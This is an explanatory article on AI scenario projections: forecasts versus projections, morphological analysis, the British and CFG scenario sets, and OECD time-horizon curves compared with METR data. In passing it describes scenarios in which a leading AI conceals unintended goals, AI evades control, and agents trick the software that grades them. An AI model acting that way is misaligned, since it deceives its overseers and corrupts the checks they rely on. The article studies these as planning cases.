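# Scenario projections of AI deployment and their use in safety planning

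## What a scenario projection is

A scenario projection is a statement of what would follow if certain conditions held in the future, without any claim that they will. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), the conditions usually concern factors such as the supply of specialised chips, the pace at which firms adopt AI systems, or the strictness of regulation. Analysts call these factors drivers because they shape the outcome. They give the drivers different values, follow each combination to some date, often 2030, and ask how a safety policy would fare in each resulting future. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five such futures. Research groups and AI developers have built others, including AI 2027, a detailed storyline with two alternative endings.

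### Forecast, projection, scenario, conditional forecast

A *forecast* is a statement of what someone expects to happen, usually with a probability. A *projection* describes what would follow from a set of assumptions, without claiming that it is expected to happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a projection in its glossary as "a potential future evolution of a quantity or set of quantities", and adds that projections, unlike predictions, depend on assumptions that may turn out false. A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of one possible future, built from stated values for the factors that drive it. The IPCC says that a scenario is neither a prediction nor a forecast. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if a given scenario occurs.

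To illustrate the differences, suppose that British motor insurers begin to use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to settle claims without human review.

| Form | Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 38% probability that agents will settle more than half of claims without review in 2030. | A poor score over many forecasts of this sort; one outcome proves little. |
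| Scenario | The cost of running agents halves every year, the regulator permits unreviewed settlement from 2028, and no fraud scandal shakes public trust. By 2030 insurers keep human staff only for disputes and serious injuries. | A contradiction among its parts. |
| Projection | If costs halve every year and the regulator permits unreviewed settlement from 2028, agents would settle 70% of claims in 2030. | The conditions hold and the share comes out far from 70%. |
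| Conditional forecast | If the scenario above occurs, there is an 80% probability that agents will settle more than half of claims in 2030. | A poor score over the cases in which the condition came true. |

The 38% and the 80% do not conflict. Write O for the outcome (agents settle more than half of claims) and S for the scenario. The forecast gives P(O), the conditional forecast gives P(O | S), and the two are related by

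P(O) = P(O | S) × P(S) + P(O | not S) × P(not S).

Suppose an outcome O has a probability of 0.8 if the scenario occurs and 0.2 if it does not, and the scenario has a probability of 0.3. Then P(O) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. A reader who mistakes the conditional probability of 0.8 for a forecast more than doubles the probability of the outcome. A projection is the output of a model, o = f(d₁, …, dₙ), for chosen values of the drivers d, rather than any of these probabilities. It can be made without estimating how likely those values are, though people have long disagreed about whether it should include such an estimate.

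Confusing predictions with projections causes practical problems. In WeatherZine's *Prediction versus Projection*, Mike MacCracken (2001) gave the example of a Gallup poll that commentators were still citing a decade later as a sign that scientists had little confidence in predictions for the 21st century. MacCracken replied that this was to be expected, since the century's climate depends on energy technology and political decisions. The same scientists could be quite confident about how far temperatures would rise *if* emissions followed a given path. He added that, for decision makers, a prediction concerns an event that is likely whatever they do, while a projection usually concerns one that their own actions could change. In the insurance case, the regulator is the clearest example of such a decision maker, because one of the projection's conditions is the regulator's own decision.

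Usage still varies. In MacCracken's usage, a projection could have a probability, and "scenario" often meant only the conditions fed into a model. The IPCC uses "scenario" to mean the whole description of how the future develops.

### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, exploratory scenarios what can happen, and normative scenarios how to reach a chosen target. Börjeson and colleagues include predictive scenarios because many practitioners call predictions scenarios, but they concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the method's early developers, would have refused to do so. Under the definitions above, a predictive scenario is a forecast or a conditional forecast.

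Most sets of AI scenarios are exploratory. An exploratory treatment of the insurance case would describe one future in which the regulator permits unreviewed settlement and another in which the regulator forbids it, without preferring either. A normative treatment starts from a desired future. If the government wanted a human to decide every serious-injury claim in 2030, the analyst would work backwards from that target to the rules and staffing it requires, which is called backcasting. Van Notten and colleagues (2003), who built a more detailed typology, found that hybrid forms were common in practice.

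The online guide *Scenario methods* lists two sub-types for each category. The distinction between the two types of exploratory scenario matters a good deal for safety planning. External scenarios vary only what lies beyond the planner's control, while strategic scenarios include the planner's own actions. A government cannot fairly test a policy against a future that already includes it, so the Government Office for Science leaves any intervention by the UK government out of its scenarios.

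### Origins at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn developed the scenario method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US military. He wrote accounts of the future as if people living in it had written them. Defence analysts often used the word "scenario" more narrowly. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) described a scenario as the events leading up to a specific crisis, and complained that the client usually named the crisis or war beforehand, so the writer only had to work out what led to it. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned to social forecasting and public policy. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* recommends plausibility but warns against keeping to the most probable events, since many real sequences of events seem plausible only because they happened.

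The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought the method into business. From 1965 Shell planned six years ahead by assuming that existing trends would continue, until its own long-range studies indicated that the oil market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that planners in Shell's French company, who knew Kahn's work, first built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of the French oil market. These scenarios gave little help with decisions. Wack concluded that planners had to separate what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning the consequences of events that had already occurred. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means high water at Benares within days. Shell began its trial of scenario planning in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973, the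 year of the oil crisis. By the usual account, for which most of the evidence comes from Shell, its managers were ready for the crisis, though not for its timing.

### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

AI forecasters mostly predict what systems will be able to do, but safety planners also need to know what people will use them for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, distinguishes three stages. A capability *exists* once a single system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include it. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Because these stages can be years apart,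 a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level or better) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

The length of the gaps is uncertain. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own adoption. Neither precedent fits an insurer's claims department very well. Handing over claims requires new procedures and liability arrangements, so it takes longer than opening a chatbot in a browser, but it doesn't require a new building, as electrifying a factory could. Researchers who answered a 2023 survey seem to have expected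 long delays, but their answers are poor evidence for the length of the gap. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, but some of that 69-year difference comes from the wording of the questions.

Deployment has at least two dimensions: how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it. The same model could draft letters for a million clerks who check every line, or approve payments overnight at a dozen banks where nobody checks anything. The first case has far more users, but an error could more easily go unnoticed in the second. The Government Office for Science includes both dimensions in its definition of adoption. A projection that reports a single adoption figure leaves one of them out.

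Three technical terms recur in such projections. *Compute* is the processing power and hardware that developers need to train and run AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For software tasks, the Government Office for Science gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. *Open-weight models* are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot control who deploys them or for what.

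Time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete alone, under test conditions, with a 50% chance of success. It does not measure deployment, because how much unsupervised work employers give a model also depends on trust, law and the consequences of mistakes.

### Deep uncertainty, and whether a scenario can be wrong

The case for scenarios rests on deep uncertainty, which exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what outside forces will act on it, or how much the different outcomes matter. A shopper choosing a supermarket queue can estimate the odds from experience, but a ministry planning for AI in 2030 has no series of similar cases to draw on, and its advisers disagree about how the system works. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach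 very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Survey medians are also unstable. The 2047 date had been 2060 a year earlier.

The Government Office for Science goes further and says that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI, where each new model settles some earlier argument about what models can do. But many decisions have to be made before the data arrive.

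Wack argued against relying on forecasts because they are usually right. They work while tomorrow resembles today, so managers come to trust them, and then they fail at the turning point, when an accurate one would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. The planners of the Channel Tunnel made a similar mistake over a longer period. Most of their studies ignored low-cost airlines and the likelihood that ferry operators would cut prices, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, passenger numbers still had not reached the predicted level. Scenarios that varied the competition would have shown the planners how much the revenue depended on competitors not changing, though not how many passengers to expect.

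Sarma and colleagues add an argument from defence planning. Officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and the consequences of being unprepared would be enormous. A probability alone is also little help in choosing a policy, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns almost nothing about whether a given measure would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to take up conditional questions.

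One objection to scenario projections is that a set of them cannot be wrong. The Government Office for Science attaches no likelihoods to its five scenarios, says they are not mutually exclusive, and expects the real future to contain elements of each, so someone could describe any outcome in 2030 as a mixture of the five. By contrast, a single scenario read literally is almost certain to be false. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) acknowledges that any fully specified scenario has an infinitesimal probability, because the number of possible futures is infinite.

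Defenders of scenario projections usually reply that scenarios are tools for testing plans and should be judged by their usefulness. This is partly right, but testing a plan against badly chosen scenarios can give false reassurance, so there has to be a way to check whether they were badly chosen.

The makers of a set of scenarios commit themselves to whatever the scenarios have in common. The four global scenarios that Shell's planners drew up in the early 1970s differed on growth, demand and the role of coal and nuclear energy, but all four assumed that the oil-producing governments would raise their tax take at a renegotiation due in 1975. The crisis came in 1973, so all four were wrong about the timing. The five British scenarios also all assume that AI capabilities will keep rising to 2030 at one speed or another, so none of them covers a complete halt.

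A scenario becomes testable when its makers write down in advance what would count as its occurring. In the insurance case, "costs halve every year" is specific enough, but "no scandal shakes public trust" needs a named survey and a threshold. The conditions should be ranges, such as a fall in costs of between 40% and 60% a year, so that the scenario covers a cluster of similar futures and has a real chance of occurring. If the makers also keep the model behind their projection, a later analyst can enter the values that the drivers actually took. If the model then returns roughly the observed share of claims, the original error lay in the assumptions about the drivers, and if it does not, the model itself was wrong. Analysts can also score conditional forecasts numerically, but only for scenarios that occur, so most of the scenarios in a set of five will go unscored.

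Planners can check scenarios against events before 2030. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers, observable events that would require revising the scenarios in which AI develops slowly. One trigger is an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, which outside evaluators can check. Another is AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. Frontier companies are in the best position to measure that share, but Sarma and colleagues expect competition and fear of regulation to make the companies reluctant to disclose it.

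## Choosing drivers and combining them into scenarios

Scenario developers start with dozens of factors that might matter and reduce them to a handful of scenarios. Two organisations have described in some detail how they did this for AI. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built a British set in 2023 and rewrote it in 2026 because AI had changed so much. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published its set in July 2025. Both used morphological analysis, in which analysts list every combination of driver values and remove the inconsistent ones.

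### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky proposed morphological analysis as a general method and applied it to problems from astronomy to technological forecasting. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) describes five steps. Analysts first state the problem as exactly as they can. They then choose the drivers and list the possible values of each, without gaps or overlaps. Third, they lay out all combinations of these values in a grid. Fourth, they compare the values two at a time and delete every combination containing a pair that cannot coexist. Finally, they survey the remaining combinations and choose from them.

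Judging pairs of values keeps the work manageable. If driver i has vᵢ possible values, there are v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ combinations, but the number of pairs is only the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over all pairs of different drivers. Johansen's example from Norwegian defence planning has four drivers: who threatens Norway (4 values), with what goal (4), by what method (8) and with what means (6). These give 768 combinations but only 176 pairs. After the analysts had judged the pairs, 12 combinations remained, and Johansen grouped them into six classes of threat, from strategic attack down to crime.

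Some of the cut of more than 98% came from a military assessment rather than pure logic. The analysts ruled out a state seizing control of the whole of Norway, because Russia was the only candidate and they judged that it lacked the capacity. This also eliminated every scenario in which an enemy overthrows the Norwegian government, since they assumed that regime change requires control of the whole territory. Johansen recommends testing alternative judgements, because changing the judgement on any pair would change the result.

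Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives three reasons for excluding a pair. In some pairs, the two options contradict each other by definition. A Swedish study of bomb shelters had "all get same shelter quality" as a policy and "only largest cities" as a location. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, for example by including a strategy of preventing earthquakes. The rest are possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs objected to giving expensive equipment to crews who weren't trained to use it. Ritchey wants analysts to keep these reasons separate so that nobody mistakes a preference for a fact. Most models keep between 1% and 10% of combinations. Models of the long-term future often keep far more, because analysts can confidently exclude less. Both AI sets kept about 41%.

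### Five British scenarios from 32 combinations

For the first British set of scenarios, described in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties with help from more than 70 experts. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning drivers that are both highly influential and highly uncertain. These were capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. GO-Science also listed changes it considered more certain, such as further gains in capability and the continued lead of a few companies, and assumed them to some extent in every scenario.

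GO-Science gave each critical uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Capability, for example, ran from gradually improving tools that respond to prompts under human oversight to an early artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals. GO-Science conceded that having only two outcomes was unrealistic, but this kept the number of combinations down to 32 (2⁵), and the writers could restore the detail later. The team then compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help identify five that were diverse and interesting enough. The methodology chapter gives the counts but not the pairs that the team ruled out, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise with different judgements.

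For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. Each of the six axes still runs between two extremes, and every scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each axis. The scale covers only what seems plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems much better than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use.

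| Axis | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and open-weight models are about as good as closed ones | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
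| Security | AI often evades control; severe misuse is widespread | AI acts as intended; misuse is rarer and milder | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | Regular use, but in certain sectors and with little autonomy | Use throughout the economy, with wide access and autonomy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers | AI mainly replaces workers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still agree on shared standards | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

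In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and legal and social constraints limit what organisations let AI do. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth, AI matches an average human at most cognitive tasks, people stay involved in most decisions, and unemployment remains stable. AI starts out equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies supply the leading systems and British unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system conceals goals its developers never intended.

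The scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in its narrative. Using all five scores on six axes, instead of only the extremes on five, gives a far larger grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Analysts could still have checked it, since it contains only 375 pairs of scores, but the Government Office for Science reports no new elimination. It updated the themes of the 2023 scenarios and replaced one scenario with Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. The current five scenarios therefore depend considerably on the vote on the earlier, coarser grid.

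### CFG's 512 combinations

CFG began with 25 parameters that could alter major decisions about AI, such as where governments direct investment or what international agreements they sign. It reduced them to nine by looking for "causal independence". It dropped parameters such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which matter mainly through their effect on another parameter, and parameters such as job losses, which mostly follow from the others.

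Each of the nine is a yes/no question about the world:

- Can AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can they speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do guardrails prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method of "scalable alignment", which would keep AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the output?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
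- Is any one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Are the weights of a very large model public?
- Have the American and Chinese governments begun a state-backed race?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, signed a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models?

Nine yes/no answers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and CFG published four exclusions.

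| Combination struck out | CFG's reason | Left |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Misalignment is a less critical concern if AI does not become highly capable | 384 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no multilateral agreement | The two leads cannot coexist while companies dominate development | 336 |
| Powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails | The set should concentrate on the cases most relevant to policy | 252 |
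| A US–China race without automated AI research | Governments would be unlikely to race without rapid, research-driven gains | 210 |

The counts in the last column can be calculated from the definitions. The alignment exclusion fixes two yes/no answers, so it removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations. The front-runner exclusion fixes three answers and removes an eighth of the remaining 384, or 48. The open-weight exclusion removes a quarter of the remaining 336, or 84. The race exclusion removes only 42 more because it overlaps with the alignment exclusion, as both concern worlds without automated research. Applying the exclusions in another order would change the intermediate counts but not the final 210.

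Some of CFG's explanations do not match its coding. CFG says it excluded open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse, but the pair it lists has inadequate guardrails, which is the case *with* misuse. Either exclusion removes a quarter of the combinations, so the total is the same, but the remaining worlds are very different. CFG's explanation of the front-runner exclusion puts the US at least a year ahead of China, while the parameter's definition puts it less than a year ahead. Under that definition, an American front-runner would be a contradiction but a Chinese one would not, so the exclusion depends on an unstated assumption that no Chinese developer will lead the world by a year.

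Taken literally, the alignment exclusion means that scalable alignment is solved in every remaining world without automated research. Yet in Plateau, CFG's scenario of stalled progress, AI agents keep learning to trick the software that grades them. CFG probably meant that alignment makes little difference in such worlds. If so, it should have merged the versions with and without solved alignment instead of deleting one.

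Only two of the four exclusions are based on whether a world could exist. CFG removed the alignment and open-weight combinations because they were less relevant, and it says the open-weight case is not unlikely. Without those two cuts, 336 combinations would remain. The race exclusion is based on plausibility, but it is doubtful because governments can race towards a capability that nobody has yet, as the United States did when it began building an atomic bomb before anyone knew that one would work.

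CFG then grouped the 210 combinations into ten narratives, because it judged that readers could manage only about ten. Within each group, if changing one more parameter would not matter to a decision-maker, CFG absorbed the variant into another story. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. Reviewers suggested, for example, that an arms race might settle into a long stand-off rather than end in acute conflict, as CFG had assumed, so CFG wrote both endings.

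The published set, in CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. One, Plateau, ends in either a modest but useful AI industry or a wave of cybercrime. The others are Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has a projected curve for computing power. *The future of AI* presents the scenarios using only two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

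The consistency test accounted for little of this selection. CFG's four exclusions cut the number of combinations by a factor of 2.4, and grouping then cut it by a factor of 21. The choice of parameters had a far larger effect, because 25 yes/no parameters would have produced over 33 million combinations, and dropping 16 of them cut that number by a factor of 65,536. In the 2023 British set, the test and the vote each cut the number by a factor of about 2.5, and the test itself relied on opinions about plausibility. Johansen accepts that the method depends heavily on judgement, but argues that its advantage is a record that outsiders can inspect. CFG's list of exclusions supports this argument, since readers can use it to find the errors described above.

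### Drivers that depend on one another

The Government Office for Science's glossary says that the axes of a scenario set should be independent, and CFG made independence a condition for choosing its nine parameters. Neither set meets that standard. The British annex lists links among all six axes, and CFG's exclusions assume that one parameter limits another. If the axes were fully independent, no outcome would rule out any other, and all 32 British combinations would have passed the consistency test.

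Ritchey argues that modellers should not insist that drivers be independent, because clashes between drivers often reveal real conflicts, as they did with the Swedish shelters. Drivers do need separate definitions, so that a writer can change one without unknowingly changing another. For example, the British decision to separate displacement from adoption lets the Augmented Growth scenario score 4 on adoption and 2 on displacement, which was not possible with the 2023 axes.

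A more serious mistake is to treat an indirect link as a direct one. Ritchey warns that if two drivers affect each other only through a third, a direct constraint between them counts the same effect twice and removes futures that could happen. For example, capable AI displaces workers only if employers use it, so an analyst who rules out "high capability, low displacement" also rules out a world in which AI is highly capable but few employers use it.

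Striking out pairs is also a crude way to represent opposing influences. *Cross-impact balance analysis*, which *Polyscene* (2026) contrasts with the morphological approach, handles these better. Analysts score how strongly each state of one driver favours or hinders each state of another, then keep the combinations in which every driver is in the state that the others favour most. Suppose they judge that high capability favours high adoption by 2 points, while strict liability law hinders it by 2 and public distrust by 1. High adoption then scores −1 and low adoption, with the signs reversed, scores +1, so very capable AI goes with low adoption in that scenario. If liability law were neutral, high adoption would score +1 and be the favoured state.

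The scores are still opinions. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) treats passing the balance test as necessary but not sufficient for a coherent narrative. The states may be compatible in pairs but still hard to justify all together.

### The link between capability and adoption

Both sets of AI scenarios tie adoption closely to capability. The Government Office for Science says it generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, because greater reliability creates more uses and more trust. It adds that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access were restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persisted, but none of its five scenarios combines the two. Adoption scores 4 or 5 wherever capability scores 3 or more.

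CFG reached a similar position by removing adoption from its drivers. One of its original 25 parameters was "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion people using AI every week, but CFG dropped it because the number of users seemed to depend on capability, competition and the state of alignment. The threshold was also a poor measure, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025 and a count of users doesn't measure autonomy. The scenarios still needed assumptions about adoption, however. Plateau, the scenario in which AI stalls, assumes that businesses will take years to integrate AI into complex processes. Slow adoption is therefore tied to that scenario, and CFG has no parameter for varying it separately when AI does not stall.

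The assumption is generally reasonable, since few people will hand important work to an unreliable system. But use can lag far behind capability. In 2026 only about one British firm in four used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did, even though AI already outperformed experts in some fields. The Government Office for Science also cites a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated more highly.

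According to the British annex, higher capability tends to increase adoption directly but reduce it indirectly through three other drivers. Higher capability tends to reduce security, concentrate access in fewer hands and weaken international cooperation, and the annex associates each of these changes with lower adoption. Nobody has measured whether the direct or the indirect effect is stronger, and the five scenarios cover only futures in which the direct effect is stronger.

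The method may partly explain the omission. Ritchey observes that when two drivers both run from low to high, analysts tend to rule out combinations of one high and one low, leaving a band of possibilities along the diagonal. High capability with low adoption is one of those combinations. GO-Science may have ruled it out in 2023, or the experts may have preferred other combinations.

### Leaving out the government's own policy

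GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios "policy off", leaving out new action by the British government so that officials could test policies against them. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, so GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. The 2026 edition follows the same rule, but GO-Science says it is better balanced, mainly because of the Augmented Growth scenario.

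Augmented Growth is a partial exception to the rule. Security in that scenario depends partly on safety standards shared by allies, including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United Kingdom. The British government presumably helped to agree those standards. An official therefore cannot use the scenario to test whether Britain should join such a scheme, because it assumes that Britain has already joined.

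A baseline without policy is also an unlikely future, and GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels and protesters fill the streets, which any real government would respond to. A policy tested against this baseline will look better than it should, because it is compared with no action instead of with what ministers would otherwise have done. Planners could correct for this by adding a version of each scenario that includes the government's most likely response, and testing the new policy against both versions.

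CFG made the opposite choice and included a multilateral safety agreement among its nine parameters. This helps governments explore what a treaty might lead to, but it makes the scenario set a poor test of whether to sign one, at least for the parties named in the agreement's definition. The treaty appears in 120 of the 210 surviving combinations because the front-runner exclusion removes only combinations without one, so this majority is no evidence that a treaty is likely.

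The Government Office for Science suggests that public trust could be one of the most important influences on AI adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention. Its scenarios exclude such intervention, which makes low adoption harder to include. Writers need another reason why few people would use capable AI.

### A missing case: capable AI, little used

One can build such a case without any new British law. Suppose by 2029 AI can do most of the work of a remote employee, as in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In 2028 British courts apply existing negligence law and hold several firms liable for serious mistakes by their AI agents. Professional insurers stop covering decisions that no qualified person has reviewed. American developers are short of computing power and reserve most of it for their own research and their largest customers at home, so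 British firms pay high prices for limited access. Hospitals use AI to draft letters and sort scans, but a doctor still reads every scan. The motor insurers in the earlier example keep their claims staff.

On the British scale, this future might score 3 for capability, 2 for distribution, 2 for security, 1 for adoption, 1 for displacement and 2 for cooperation. Despite the low adoption score, some groups still use AI. The developers run thousands of agents on AI research, which faces no objections from patients or insurers, and criminals use open-weight models without needing liability cover.

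Competition is the main reason to doubt the case. The Government Office for Science expects that if AI becomes much cheaper than human labour, firms that adopt it quickly will outcompete the rest, and some will accept the legal risk. That argument is strong for software, where mistakes are often easy to find and correct, but weaker for medicine, law and insurance, where the same courts and insurers constrain every competitor in the country. Adoption might well catch up during the 2030s, a possibility also raised in Slow Burn's outlook to 2040. But the scores describe 2030, so the case only requires the barriers to last until then.

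Without a scenario that combines advanced AI with low adoption, planners cannot separate the effects of capability from those of adoption. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British set, it chose the three scenarios with advanced AI, whose adoption scores are 4, 5 and 4. If a hospital staffing plan depended on AI saving doctors' time, none of the three would show what happens when the technology works but doesn't save that time.

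The gap also matters for safety. A regulator might plan to detect dangerous AI behaviour through incident reports from businesses that use AI. In all three advanced British scenarios, AI is used across the economy, so many businesses could report. In the missing case, few would have anything to report, while the most capable systems would run inside the companies that built them. The only existing scenario with low adoption is Slow Burn, where AI is weaker and cyber defences generally keep up with attacks. If AI were more capable but adoption stayed low, hospitals and local councils could face attackers with far better tools than their own.

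## Turning storylines into numbers

Planners can compare futures using scores, such as 3 for capability or 1 for adoption, but a regulator can't learn from those scores how long a task AI systems can complete, how many systems will be running or how much electricity they will need. Scenario developers estimate these quantities either by extending a measured trend or by multiplying the factors that make up a total. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) extended a trend in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

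### Four curves for the time horizon

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and wrote four scenarios: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. For each scenario, they scored AI in 2030 on nine OECD indicators, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. A score of 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. These scores stay the same in Progress Stalls, while in Progress Accelerates the two robotics indicators rise to 4 and the other seven to 5.

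The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at about their current relative rates. Each scenario has two variants that drop this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems improve quickly at most things but not at memory. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, though the experts they consulted mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

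To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues attached a curve to each one, using the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Let H₀ be the time horizon at the start, T₀ the length of the first doubling, and t the number of months since the start. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

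T₀ + rT₀ + r²T₀ + … + rⁿ⁻¹T₀ = T₀(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1) months.

Solving this for n and substituting the result into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives the formulas for slowing progress (r = 1.3) and accelerating progress (r = 0.9).

| Scenario | Assumption | Time horizon after t months | OECD figure for software tasks, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 2H₀ | 4 hours |
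| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | H₀ × (1 + 0.3t/T₀)^2.64 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | H₀ × 2^(t/T₀) | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.58) | More than 1 month |

The accelerating curve's doublings take T₀, 0.9T₀, 0.81T₀ and so on, which add up to 10T₀, or 70 months for software. Counting from August 2025, the curve would therefore become infinite in June 2031. The formula stops making sense well before then, because by June 2030 it gives a time horizon of about 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

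Hobbs and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping every curve at 43,830 minutes and reporting anything longer as more than one month. They assume that the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator of capability beyond this point. But 43,830 minutes is 730 hours, a calendar month including nights and weekends. The time horizon counts hours of human work, so at 40 hours a week the cut-off is about 18 weeks of work. For the same reason, the "24 days" under Progress Continues is nearly 15 working weeks, although the scenario's text describes tasks that take a person roughly a month.

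Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% acceleration is relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the capabilities in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The initial doubling time matters just as much. They applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for autonomous driving. With 10% acceleration, the curve would become infinite after 25 months for science questions and after 200 months for driving.

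### Testing the curves against METR's measurements

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the natural starting point for a test. Hobbs and colleagues give its time horizon as 217 minutes in their text but 137 minutes in a table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so someone probably misread "2 hours 17" as 217. The published projections use the correct figure. Eight doublings of 137 minutes give the 24 days in the table above, whereas eight doublings of 217 minutes would pass the cut-off.

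By coincidence, 217 is close to METR's later estimate for GPT-5. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. This raised the estimate from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. A fair test therefore has to start with an estimate from the same task set as the later measurements. The table shows each curve's value for November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release.

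| Scenario | Starting from 137 minutes (old tasks) | Starting from 214 minutes (January 2026 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Progress Slows | 8.5 hours | 13.2 hours |
| Progress Continues | 10.1 hours | 15.8 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 11.2 hours | 17.4 hours |

Starting from the misprinted 217 minutes gives about 16 hours for constant doubling and 18 for accelerating progress.

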